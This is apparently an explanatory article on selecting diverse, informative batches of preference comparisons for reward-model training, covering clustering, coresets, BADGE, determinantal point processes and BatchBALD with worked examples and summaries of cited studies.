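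Embeddings from a frozen model avoid this. For the term that rewards prompt coverage, Melo and colleagues compute the distances between prompts once, before selection starts. But those distances then can't improve as new labels come in, even if they poorly match what annotators care about.

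## How do clustering and coresets spread a batch?

The simplest way to spread out a batch is to cap each prompt at one comparison, which doesn't require computing distances. A developer can do this by working down the ranking and skipping any comparison whose prompt is already in the batch. In BALD's batches on the TL;DR data, the cap would replace the repeats with the next-best comparisons on new posts. The cap takes almost no computing time and works with any acquisition score.

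The cap can be too strict, since it would reject one of the two vaccine comparisons. It can also leave a batch unfilled. Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts per round and tested batches of up to 1,000 comparisons, so a cap of one comparison per prompt would fill only half of the largest batch. A cap of two would fill it only by taking exactly two comparisons from every prompt, whatever their scores.

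A bigger gap is that the cap can't catch near-copies with different prompts, such as the two refusal comparisons.

### Clustering a shortlist

Bıyık and Sadigh proposed three rules that identify near-copies by the distance between their difference vectors. Each rule first scores the whole pool and shortlists the N most informative queries. The researchers set N to 20 times the batch size, or 200 for a batch of ten. Every shortlisted query has a fairly high score, so the second step can select queries by how much they differ.

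The first rule, k-medoids, divides the shortlist into k clusters of queries with similar difference vectors ψ and selects the medoid of each cluster, the query with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. The k-means algorithm instead represents each cluster by its average ψ, which may not correspond to any real comparison.

The second rule, boundary medoids, runs k-medoids only on queries at the edge of the shortlist, where they tend to be farther apart. The edge is the boundary of the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. In the illustration with 16 difference vectors, seven lie on the boundary, and the rule picks five of them.

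The boundary medoids method is unlikely to help with language-model embeddings. The robot tasks had between three and six features, but an embedding can have thousands. In 199 or more dimensions, 200 points are all corners of their convex hull unless they are arranged in some special way. Restricting the choice to the boundary then excludes no points, and the method becomes ordinary k-medoids. Bıyık and colleagues also warn that finding the boundary efficiently isn't always possible.

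Neither rule uses the acquisition scores after making the shortlist, so N controls the balance between information and variety. If N equals k and all the shortlisted queries are on the boundary, both rules reduce to top-k selection. If N is the size of the pool, the scores have no effect.

### Successive elimination

The third rule, successive elimination, finds the two closest queries on the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until k are left.

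Suppose the shortlist has five queries and k = 2. The first feature is length, and the second is friendliness:

| Query | ψ | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| V | (2.0, 0.0) | 0.53 |
| W | (2.1, 0.1) | 0.50 |
| X | (1.7, 0.4) | 0.51 |
| Y | (0.2, 1.9) | 0.39 |
| Z | (0.6, 1.5) | 0.42 |

Top-k selection would take V and X, which are both mainly about length. Successive elimination goes through three steps:

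1. V and W are closest, at a distance of 0.14. W has the lower score, so the rule drops it.
2. V and X are now closest, at 0.50. The rule drops X.
3. Y and Z are closest, at 0.57. The rule drops Y.

The batch is V, a query about length, and Z, a query mainly about friendliness. V and W are equally central to their cluster, so k-medoids could have returned W even though V has a higher score. That can't happen with successive elimination, which also never drops the query with the highest score.

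The example depends on a consistent order of responses. If W's responses were swapped, its ψ would be (−2.1, −0.1), and its distance from V would be 4.10. The rule would then drop X, Y and Z in turn and return V and W, the closest pair of near-copies on the list. If distances are measured between the products ψψᵀ instead, the rule returns V and Z whichever way W's responses are ordered.

The shortlist can also undermine all three rules because top-k selection produces it. If the pool contains more than N near-copies of the best query, they could fill the shortlist, and no later step could add variety. Developers can reduce this risk by increasing N or by applying a per-prompt cap before making the shortlist. Skipping the shortlist works poorly for successive elimination, because an isolated query with a score close to zero is rarely part of the closest pair and could remain until the end.

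Biyik and colleagues compared the rules on five simulated robot tasks, using batches of ten and 100 random reward functions per task. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights over 60 queries, or 90 on the hardest task. Successive elimination did best among these rules, followed by boundary medoids, k-medoids and top-k selection, but a determinantal point process usually beat them all. K-medoids beat top-k except on Lunar Lander, the task with the most features, where the two did about equally well.

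The simulated users in this comparison never made mistakes, which favors variety. Bıyık and Sadigh had earlier included label noise in one simulated system, which they ran ten times. The average ranking was the same, and all three rules beat top-k selection significantly, but the evidence that boundary medoids differed from the other two was weak. Bıyık and Sadigh also used successive elimination to learn the preferences of ten people, who answered 150 queries on each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, but they didn't test other rules on people, so we can't tell how much elimination contributed.

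Finding the best possible batch is computationally intractable, since there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten queries from 200, but these approximations are tractable. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests, successive elimination took 3.8 to 5.5 seconds per query, compared with 3.8 to 5.4 for top-k selection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore overstates the problem when it says that researchers rarely consider diverse batches because selecting them is computationally intractable. Vendor-sized batches are harder because they need much longer shortlists.

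### Coresets that cover the pool

A coreset is a small subset that represents the whole pool, but researchers use the word for two different goals. One is to leave no part of the pool far from a chosen example. Sener and Savarese (2017) chose images this way in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treating the choice as a k-center problem. The problem is to pick k centers that minimize the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any point to its nearest center.

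Finding the best centers is computationally hard, but a greedy rule that repeatedly adds the point farthest from its nearest center guarantees a radius at most twice the minimum. Comparisons labeled in earlier rounds can serve as initial centers, which steers the new batch toward regions without labels.

In the five-query example, the greedy rule starts from V and adds Y, which is 2.62 away. Y has the lowest score in the table, but k-center doesn't use scores. Every query is then within 0.57 of either V or Y.

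The greedy rule's weakness is that it favors outliers. Suppose the pool also has a comparison between a normal answer and a garbled one, with ψ = (−4, −3). This query is 6.71 from V, so the greedy rule would choose it instead of Y. The batch would then cover friendliness only where it coincides with length, and one label would just confirm that annotators dislike garbled text. This choice is right by the k-center criterion, because omitting the garbled comparison would leave a radius of more than 6. A k-medoids rule is less sensitive to outliers because it minimizes an average distance, which one extreme point affects less. Sener and Savarese also used a version of k-center that can leave a limited number of outliers uncovered.

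The justification for covering is a proof about training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its labels. Under smoothness assumptions, a small covering radius limits how far the average loss on the chosen examples can be from the average over the whole pool. But the proof also assumes that the model fits the chosen labels perfectly, which is a reasonable approximation for clear images but a poor one for noisy preference labels.

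### Coresets that approximate the training loss

The other kind of coreset is a small set of weighted examples whose total loss is close to that of the full dataset for every plausible setting of the parameters. In *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression*, Huggins, Campbell and Broderick (2016) show how to find such a set for logistic regression. A Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward is a form of logistic regression, so their method applies to it.

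A coreset for the loss differs from a covering because it gives each chosen comparison a weight. Suppose a dataset has 100 near-copies of one comparison about length and a single comparison about friendliness. The coreset could keep one copy with a weight of 100 and the friendliness comparison with a weight of 1. K-center, a covering method, could choose the same two comparisons, but it wouldn't show that one of them represents 100.

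Huggins and colleagues select examples at random, with a higher probability for those that could account for a large share of the total loss. They give each chosen example a weight inversely proportional to its probability, so that the weighted loss matches the total loss on average. An unusual example is likely to be included because no other example can represent it.

This method was designed to compress labeled data, but a batch has to be chosen before its labels exist. The loss on a comparison is log(1 + e^(−w·ψ)), where w is the vector of reward weights and ψ is the winner's features minus the loser's. With the earlier weights of 1 and 0.5, the loss might be 0.03 if the annotator picks the predicted winner, giving ψ = (3, 1), and 3.53 if they pick the other option, giving ψ = (−3, −1). Before labeling, nobody knows which loss the coreset should approximate. A selection rule has to guess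 the label or average over both answers, so the guarantee for labeled data no longer applies directly.

### BADGE

*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces BADGE, which also uses a guessed label, but uses it to combine uncertainty and variety in one vector. The vector for each example is the last-layer gradient it would produce if the model's prediction were correct.

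For a Bradley-Terry model whose last layer computes r = w·features, the gradient has a simple form. Let p be the predicted probability that the first response wins. If it does win, the loss is −log p and its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − p)ψ. If the second response wins, the loss is −log(1 − p) and the gradient is pψ. BADGE assumes the more likely outcome:

g = −(1 − p)ψ if p > 0.5, and g = pψ if p < 0.5

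In both cases, the length of g is min(p, 1 − p) times the length of ψ, so g is long when the model is uncertain and the responses differ strongly. The other outcome would give a gradient at least as long, so the length of g is a lower bound on the gradient's length whichever label is given. This explains the "lower bounds" in the paper's title.

Swapping the responses turns ψ into −ψ and p into 1 − p. If p was above 0.5, the second formula now applies and gives (1 − p)(−ψ), the same vector as before. BADGE therefore needs no extra step to handle response order correctly, except at an exact tie, where the predicted winner is arbitrary.

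BADGE chooses a batch with k-means++ seeding, a method originally designed to pick starting points for k-means. After the first pick, it draws each new example at random, with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest example already in the batch. Examples with small gradients lie close together near zero, so they are unlikely to fill the batch. Because the draws are random, an outlier is likely but not certain to be chosen, whereas greedy k-center would be certain to choose it.

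Near-ties, however, cause trouble. The four queries from the earlier example of swapped responses, again with reward weights of 1 and 0.5, have these gradients:

| Query | ψ | p | g | Length of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 97% | (−0.09, −0.03) | 0.09 |
| B | (1, 3) | 92% | (−0.08, −0.23) | 0.24 |
| C | (1, −1.9) | 51% | (−0.49, 0.93) | 1.05 |
| D | (1, −2.1) | 49% | (0.49, −1.02) | 1.13 |

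The near-copies C and D end up far apart, as with orienting ψ. Their gradients are 2.18 apart, while those of A and B are only 0.20 apart. If C is the first pick, k-means++ seeding has a 65% chance of choosing D next.

One fix is to measure the distance between two gradients as the smaller of ‖g − h‖ and ‖g + h‖, which ignores their signs. The chance of choosing D after C then falls to about 0.5%. It also removes the problem at exact ties.

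BADGE doesn't solve the problem of label noise, because it uses a single model's prediction and so can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The pair of summaries that split annotators eleven to eleven would get the largest possible multiplier, 0.5, even if the model had learned the pair's preference probability perfectly. Ash and colleagues tested BADGE on classification tasks, where this limitation matters less.

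### Coverage and clustering in robot simulations

An early test of k-center on preference data found no benefit. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare short clips of robot behavior. They tested selection rules with PEBBLE, which trains a reward model and a robot's behavior together, on making a four-legged robot walk. They ran each rule ten times, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries.

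The coverage rule drew random candidates and applied greedy k-center to them. Two hybrid rules kept the most uncertain candidates and then applied k-center to those. Ranking by uncertainty alone gave the best results, both with ensemble disagreement and with the entropy of a single prediction. Coverage-based selection did no better than uniform random sampling and took longer.

The distance measure may be part of the problem. Lee and colleagues joined the robot's states from both clips into one long list and compared the lists by Euclidean distance. Two clips of the same walk could be far apart if one started half a step later, even if a teacher would rate them equally. The distance also depends on which clip comes first in the list. Lee and colleagues expect this to have little effect because the same two clips are very unlikely to be drawn in both orders. That argument doesn't cover near-copies,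 which are more common than exact repeats.

Their results are also a reason to keep ties. When the simulated teacher could call two clips equally good, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still trained better robots. A tie is evidence that the reward model should give the two clips similar rewards. Annotators who must choose a winner can't provide that information in a single answer.

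Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, took a different view of similarity. They argue that clips that look different often have similar value, so spreading queries over the robot's states can produce many varied examples of bad behavior. Their method, whose name stands for diverse, uncertain, on-policy, chooses queries in three stages:

1. It samples past trajectories, favoring those that the robot's current policy would be likely to produce, and pairs up clips from them.
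2. It discards pairs on which all members of an ensemble predict the same winner. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability and keeps the top ones.
3. It clusters these with k-means and takes the query closest to the center of each cluster.

To cluster queries, DUO represents each one by the difference in predicted reward between its two clips at every time step, so two 50-step clips give a list of 50 numbers. It chooses the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another would barely reduce the distances within clusters. A redundant set of candidates therefore produces a smaller batch instead of one filled out with near-copies.

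Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods on seven simulated tasks, running each method five times with a teacher that made no mistakes. DUO gave the best results on five tasks and came slightly behind a method called QPA on another. On the seventh, opening a door, all the methods reached a similar success rate, but DUO needed only about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost all the queries they were allowed.

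These results aren't due to clustering alone. DUO's smaller batches spread its queries over a longer period of training, so more of them concerned the robot's later behavior. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on the four-legged walking task, all of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Like DUO, QPA favors clips that match the current policy, and its strong results suggest that choosing such clips also helps DUO. DUO performed worse when any one of its stages was removed.

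The researchers also asked one person to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg, using 150 queries with each method. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE barely stood up. The ten trials tested the same trained robot, so the result is one successful training run with DUO and one failed run with PEBBLE, both taught by a person who already knew the task.

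DUO's clustering would need changes for language models, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work. Most reward models give one number for a whole response, so the list of differences would shrink to just the predicted reward gap. A comparison about length and one about accuracy would then fall into the same cluster whenever their gaps were similar. Clustering on the last-layer ψ would separate them if the reward model has learned both features. With either representation, k-means would also need a correction for swapped responses.

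### Coresets for language models

Researchers have also applied coresets to language-model data. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) used classical coreset selection to find varied inputs for annotation and extracted the embeddings in two ways. Shen and colleagues included the method of Huggins and colleagues among eight selection rules, applying it to the last-layer features of their reward model.

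The researchers tested the rules on responses from three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, using prompts from one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. In each round, the rules chose from 20,000 candidate comparisons, and the researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

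The coreset did worse than two versions of D-optimal design, which chooses comparisons to maximize the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Its results also varied more from run to run, as did those of the other rules. The labels came from a model, so the test doesn't show how the coreset would perform with annotators who disagree.

A smaller experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests a reason for the difference. They had each rule choose comparisons between points on a plane, where they could plot the choices. The coreset spread its comparisons widely, but it often paired points with very different rewards, which makes the label easy to predict. D-optimal design also chose varied comparisons, but the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information gives more weight to those with uncertain outcomes.

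## How do determinantal point processes trade informativeness against similarity?

Bıyık and Sadigh's rules shortlist comparisons by acquisition score, then mostly use distances to spread the batch across the shortlist. A determinantal point process (DPP) combines scores and distances into one number for the whole batch, so a selection rule can give up a little informativeness for a lot of variety.

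Kulesza (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, traces these processes to random matrix theory and quantum physics, and applies one to choosing sentences for a summary, which should be relevant without repeating each other. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning*, describe other uses that need this balance, such as picking search results and building timelines of news stories.

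### The determinant of a batch

A DPP gives a probability to every subset of a pool. It uses a kernel matrix L, a square table with one row and one column for each query. Each batch A has its own block of the table, L_A, which contains only the rows and columns of the queries in the batch. The probability of the batch is proportional to the determinant of that block:

P(A) ∝ det(L_A)

A determinant is a single number computed from a square table. For a batch of two queries, i and j, it is L_ii × L_jj − L_ij × L_ji. The subtracted product grows with the similarity of the two queries, so similar queries are less likely to appear together. L must be positive semidefinite, which ensures that none of these determinants is negative.

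Biyik and colleagues build the kernel from a score q for each query and a similarity S for each pair:

L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j, where S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

A query's score is the expected information from its answer, the same quantity as BALD. The similarity is a Gaussian kernel, equal to 1 for two identical difference vectors and close to 0 for two that are far apart. The width σ sets how far apart the vectors must be for the similarity to be close to 0.

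Every entry in row i contains the factor q_i, and so does every entry in column i. The scores can therefore come out of the determinant:

det(L_A) = (product of all q² in the batch) × det(S_A)

Maximizing the product of scores alone would select the top-k batch. The other factor, det(S_A), is 1 when every pair of queries has zero similarity and 0 when any two queries are identical.

Suppose a batch already has a query with a score of 1, and there are two candidates for the second place:

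| Candidate | Score | Similarity to the first query | Determinant of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 1 | 0.95 | 1 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.0975 |
| Different query | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.64 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.634 |

Top-k selection would take the near-copy because it has the higher score. Under the DPP, the pair with the different query is 6.5 times as likely as the pair with the near-copy. The different query would remain the better choice until its score fell to about 0.31.

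### The determinant as a squared volume

*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) explains geometrically why this works. Each query is an arrow whose length is its score, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their similarity. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, which is the area of a parallelogram for two arrows and the volume of a slanted box for three.

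A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so the near-copy and the first query span a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.31. The different query has a shorter arrow, but its angle to the first is 84 degrees, so the pair spans an area of 0.80. Squaring these areas gives the determinants in the table. Longer arrows and wider angles both increase the volume.

Volume also accounts for redundancy that pairwise distances can miss. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), which uses a determinant to reward varied responses during training, gives the example of responses in tight clusters that are far apart. The average distance between responses is high, but the determinant is close to zero because each cluster contains near-copies.

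### Drawing a batch or finding the most probable one

An ordinary DPP lets the number of queries in a set vary. Doubling every score multiplies the determinant by 4 for each query in the set, which makes large sets more likely. Kulesza and Taskar argue in *K-DPPs* that when users know the size they want, modeling the size wastes effort and biases which items appear. Their k-DPP assigns probability only to sets of size k. Doubling every score then multiplies all the determinants by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

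The two ways to get a batch from a k-DPP are to draw one at random according to its probabilities and to look for the most probable batch, called the mode.

The five queries from the successive elimination example show the difference. V, W and X are mainly about length, and Y and Z are mainly about friendliness. With a kernel width of 1, the ten possible batches of two have these probabilities:

| Batch | Probability |
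|---|---|
| V and Z | 16.7% |
| W and Z | 14.8% |
| V and Y | 14.6% |
| X and Z | 14.3% |
| X and Y | 13.3% |
| W and Y | 13.0% |
| V and X | 5.5% |
| W and X | 4.9% |
| Y and Z | 2.5% |
| V and W | 0.5% |

The most probable batch is V and Z, the same batch that successive elimination chose. A random draw from the process returns that batch one time in six, but it returns a pair with one query on each subject 87% of the time. Choosing two queries uniformly at random would do so 60% of the time.

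Bıyık, Anari and colleagues compared the two approaches on a synthetic classification problem with 1,000 points, repeating the test 100 times. Accuracy was very similar, but finding an approximate mode was faster, so Bıyık and colleagues use the mode for preference queries.

### Why the search is hard, and how greedy selection approximates it

Finding the exact mode is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every pool. To see why, suppose every query has a score of 1, and any two queries have a similarity of either zero or some small positive number. The determinant is then 1 if no two queries in the batch are similar, and less than 1 otherwise. An algorithm that found the batch of k queries with the largest determinant would therefore show whether the pool contains k queries, no two of which are similar. This is the independent set problem from graph theory, which is NP-hard.

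Finding a nearly optimal batch is also hard. *Some Inapproximability Results of MAP Inference and Exponentiated Determinantal Point Processes* (2021) cites a proof that, for some constant c greater than zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee a determinant within a factor of 2^(ck) of the best, a factor that grows exponentially with the batch size k.

Greedy joint selection avoids the search by building the batch one query at a time:

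1. Start with the query that has the highest score.
2. For each remaining query, calculate the determinant that the batch would have if it were added.
3. Add the query that gives the largest determinant, and repeat until the batch has k queries.

In the five-query example, this rule takes V and then Z. For a third query, adding X would multiply the determinant by 0.048, Y by 0.041, and W by only 0.005. W has nearly the highest score in the pool, but its arrow almost coincides with V's, so the volume would be close to zero. X is also fairly similar to V, but its high score makes up for that.

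Greedy selection can't undo an early choice. Suppose the top query tests length and friendliness equally and scores 1. A second query tests only length, and a third tests only friendliness. These two each score 0.95 and have a similarity of 0.71 to the top query, but no similarity to each other. Greedy selection picks the top query and then one of the others, which gives a determinant of 0.45. The second and third queries together would have given 0.81.

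Biyik and colleagues also developed a method with a better guarantee, called maximum coordinate rounding. It first solves an easier version of the problem, in which a batch can contain fractions of queries, and then rounds the answer to whole queries. For a batch of k queries, the resulting determinant is at most e^k times smaller than the best possible. With ten queries, that is a factor of about 22,000, which is less severe than it sounds because lowering every score in the batch by 39% would shrink the determinant by the same factor.

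They compared greedy selection with rounding on random pools of 200 queries with equal scores. Rounding found an equal or larger determinant in 93% of trials with batches of three and 97% with batches of twenty. They still used greedy selection in their learning experiments because rounding takes much more computation for large batches. The comparison measured only determinants, not whether larger ones lead to better learning.

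### Setting the exponent and the kernel width

Two exponents control the balance between scores and variety. Biyik and colleagues raise each score to a power γ before putting it in the kernel. A larger γ gives scores more weight, and γ = 0 removes their influence. They also raise the determinant to a power α, and a larger α makes varied batches more likely in random draws. When searching for the most probable batch, only the ratio of γ to α matters, so α can stay at 1.

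The kernel width σ determines which queries count as similar. In the five-query example, changing either setting changes the most probable batch:

| Width σ | Exponent γ | Most probable batch of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | V and X |
| 1 | 1 | V and Z |
| 3 | 1 | V and Y |
| 1 | 4 | V and X |
| 1 | 0 | Y with either V or W |

With a narrow kernel, all the queries count as dissimilar and the DPP reduces to top-k selection. A wide kernel favors queries that are very far apart, so Y replaces Z even though Y has a lower score. Raising γ to 4 restores the top-k batch, even though V and X are still similar under the kernel.

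Biyik and colleagues set γ to 1 and σ to the expected distance between the closest two of k random points in a space where every feature lies between 0 and 1. This rule requires no labels, but if the features were on a much larger scale, the method would become top-k selection without warning. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026), which uses almost the same method in materials science, rescales the features of its shortlisted candidates before calculating similarities.

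The exponent γ may matter less than the width once a shortlist has removed the low scores. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues tuned γ separately for four robot tasks, using simulated reward functions that they kept out of the final test. They chose 0 for a driving task, 1 for two other tasks and 4 for the last, but they found that γ had only a slight effect and that the best value was hard to identify. The choice of 0 for driving means that choosing purely for variety within the shortlist worked about as well as using the scores.

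### The rank limit

A linear kernel can replace the Gaussian one. It measures the similarity of two queries by the dot product of their feature vectors, and it is the kernel most closely connected to D-optimal design. But with d features, the arrows lie in a d-dimensional space, which has at most d independent directions. A batch of more than d queries therefore spans no volume, just as three arrows drawn on a sheet of paper can't form a box with any height.

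Every batch of more than d queries therefore has a determinant of zero, and the DPP can't rank these batches. Biyik and colleagues' robot tasks have between three and six features, so with a linear kernel all their batches of ten would tie at zero. Greedy selection would choose the first d queries sensibly, but then all remaining candidates would tie.

Comparisons that share responses can make the determinant zero at even smaller batch sizes. Three responses make three comparisons, but only two of the three feature differences are linearly independent. A linear kernel therefore gives any batch with all three comparisons a determinant of zero, even with 4,096 features.

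The extra query can be useful, even though a determinant of zero suggests otherwise. It would be worthless only if d answers could reveal the d reward weights exactly. An answer reveals only which response won, and annotators make mistakes, so a fifth comparison can still improve the estimates of four weights.

The Gaussian kernel avoids the limit because its similarities correspond to arrows in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where any number of distinct queries can have independent directions. Suppose length is the only feature and three queries have length differences of 1, 2 and 3. A linear kernel gives every pair a determinant of zero. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and equal scores of 1, the determinant for the queries at 1 and 2 is 0.63, and the determinant for all three is 0.35.

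Exact copies still give a determinant of zero, which is correct if a second label adds nothing. A very wide kernel can also make the determinants of large batches so small that rounding errors affect the ranking.

A Gaussian kernel on ψ also loses a useful property of the linear kernel, whose determinant stays the same when a comparison's responses are swapped. The swap reverses the comparison's arrow, but the reversed arrow spans the same volume. If W's responses were swapped in the five-query example, its Gaussian similarity to V would fall from 0.99 to almost zero. V and W would then become the most probable batch, even though they are the closest near-copies in the pool. Computing the Gaussian similarity from distances between the products ψψᵀ, with a suitable width, would fix this without bringing back the rank limit.

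### Five simulated robot tasks

Biyik and colleagues ran the main test of DPPs on preference queries as part of the same comparison that tested the clustering rules. The five simulated tasks were a robot arm reaching for an object, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into a basket, a spacecraft landing, and a swimming robot. For each task, the researchers generated 500,000 candidate queries by pairing trajectories made of random actions, and simulated 100 users with different reward functions.

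In each round, every method chose ten queries from a shortlist of 200. From best to worst, judged over the entire learning curve, the overall ranking was:

1. DPP, with greedy selection of the mode
2. Successive elimination
3. Simulated annealing
4. Boundary medoids
5. K-medoids
6. Top-k selection

Simulated annealing is a randomized search that sometimes accepts a worse batch to avoid getting stuck. Here it searched directly for the batch whose answers would together provide the most information. It came third, but the researchers limited its running time to match the slowest of the other methods, so the result doesn't show that this is the wrong goal. The DPP got better results with a simpler objective and slightly less time.

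The DPP beat every other method on four of the five tasks, with p-values below 0.005. Successive elimination did best on the fifth, Lunar Lander, which has the most features and was the hardest to learn. The DPP's kernel width could be part of the reason, since the researchers set it by a general rule and successive elimination doesn't need a kernel width. But one exception isn't enough to show that DPPs get worse as the number of features grows.

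Earlier experiments by Bıyık and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different acquisition score and 100,000 candidate queries per task. After 30 queries, the DPP significantly outperformed all four other batch methods on three tasks and tied with successive elimination on the fourth.

Biyik and colleagues also timed the methods, including one that creates a new query after every answer. Their timings, in seconds per query, show that choosing for variety adds almost nothing to the cost of top-k selection:

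| Task | Features | Top-k | DPP | One query at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch (robot arm) | 4 | 3.34 | 3.36 | Too slow to measure |
| Driver | 4 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 36.42 |
| Tosser | 4 | 2.88 | 2.89 | 46.21 |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 3.03 | 3.04 | 69.42 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 2.87 | 2.89 | 146.32 |

The DPP was between 13 and 51 times as fast as choosing one query at a time. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because the batch methods picked from trajectories generated in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space for each new query. That search also failed to find good queries on Lunar Lander and Tosser, so the comparison doesn't show how many extra labels batching requires.

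The researchers also compared learning in the first four minutes of computation, averaged over 100 runs. The DPP clearly outperformed both one-at-a-time selection and random queries. In four minutes it can choose about 80 queries, while the one-at-a-time method can create six or seven on Driver and one on Swimmer. This advantage would be smaller in language-model annotation. If a comparison takes an annotator five minutes, as Gleave and Irving estimate, saving half a minute of computing matters less than letting many people label in parallel.

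One of two larger obstacles to applying these results to language models is that the simulated users made no mistakes, so asking nearly the same question twice was almost always a waste. A DPP gives zero probability to any batch with two identical queries, however noisy the labels are. But at the error rate estimated earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, a second copy keeps 59% of its value. A DPP could therefore replace a useful repeat with a different query that has a very low score.

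The other obstacle is that distances between language-model embeddings may not be relevant to the reward. The researchers designed a few features by hand for each task to describe what a user might care about, such as speed or distance to another car. The true reward was a weighted sum of these same features, so distances between ψ vectors were bound to be relevant.

The study with ten people doesn't test the DPP, because it used successive elimination.

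### Determinantal point processes for language-model data

No published test appears to have used a DPP to choose language-model comparisons for people to label. Recent work on selecting such comparisons tends to use experimental design instead. For example, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) optimizes a probability distribution over 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, then draws the training pairs from it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* covers D-optimal designs in its review of related work, but not DPPs.

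Researchers use DPPs for other kinds of language-model data. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) lists earlier applications to pre-training, instruction tuning, data annotation and choosing examples for a prompt. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) includes a DPP among the standard methods for choosing varied prompts to annotate. These applications select single texts, so shared responses and the order of two options aren't an issue.

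The benefits of using a DPP can be small. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses greedy selection with a k-DPP to pick varied reference examples for judging how confident a model is, but this did only slightly better than choosing them at random.

Variety can also reduce quality. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares ways of getting a set of varied responses to grade-school math problems. Two of them apply a DPP to a pool of responses, either drawing a set at random or looking for the most probable one:

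| Method | Log-determinant (higher is more varied) | Accuracy of each response | Chance that at least one of ten is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −20.0 | 68% | 92.5% |
| DPP, random draw | −15.8 | 57% | 91.5% |
| DPP, most probable set | −9.6 | 50% | 91.5% |

Looking for the most probable set produced much more variety than a random draw, but the individual responses were less accurate. The set was also slightly less likely to contain a correct answer than one from ordinary sampling. Inaccurate responses are less of a problem when collecting labels, because a reward model has to learn to recognize them. But a comparison between a correct answer and an obviously wrong one has a predictable label, so a DPP for preference data would need scores that keep such comparisons out of the batch.

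## How can the information in a whole batch be measured?

Developers using a determinantal point process choose how much weight to give variety when they set its exponents and kernel width. Computing BALD for all k labels together avoids this choice because it measures the information in the whole batch. A near-copy of another comparison then counts only for the information its label would add to the rest of the batch.

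Kirsch and colleagues call this score BatchBALD. It is the mutual information between the batch's labels and the model's parameters, or the average amount by which all k answers together would reduce the uncertainty about the parameters:

BatchBALD = joint entropy of the k labels − average entropy of the k labels when the parameters are known

The second term is easy to compute because it is just the sum of the label noise in each query. The joint entropy takes more work because it needs the probability of every combination of answers. For queries 1 and 2 from the earlier example, which both set a long answer against a short one and have 10% label noise, there are four combinations:

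| Query 1 | Query 2 | If annotators prefer long | If annotators prefer short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | long | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| long | short | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| short | long | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| short | short | 1% | 81% | 41% |

The entropy of the last column is 1.680 bits. Label noise accounts for 0.938 bits, which leaves the 0.742 bits given earlier. For queries 1 and 3, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. Subtracting 1.079 bits of noise leaves 0.921 bits.

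Another way to extend BALD would be to measure the information that all the labels share. Kirsch and colleagues warn that maximizing this would select similar queries, whereas a batch needs diverse ones.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

A new query can add less information as the batch grows. Its label adds its entropy given the labels already in the batch, minus its noise. On average, knowing more labels can only make the new one easier to predict, while the noise stays the same. The four copies of query 1 followed this pattern, adding 0.531, 0.211, 0.120 and 0.060 bits. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular.

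The diminishing-returns property depends on the labels being independent once the parameters are known, and annotators can break that assumption. If an annotator always clicks the response on the left, each label looks like a preference on its own, and the habit is visible only across several labels. A second label from that annotator could therefore be more informative than the first.

When the assumption holds, greedy joint selection has a guarantee. Kirsch and colleagues prove that a batch built one query at a time has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. The argument compares the greedy batch so far with the best batch of k queries:

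1. Adding all k queries from the best batch would at least close the gap in information between the two.
2. Because of diminishing returns, the separate contributions of those k queries add up to at least the gap, so one of them contributes at least 1/k of it.
3. Greedy selection takes the query with the largest contribution, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.
4. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains, which is always less than 1/e.

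For a batch of ten, this is 65%. The guarantee covers the worst case, and it applies to information as the current model estimates it. If every plausible model makes the same mistake, the model may learn little from a batch with a high score.

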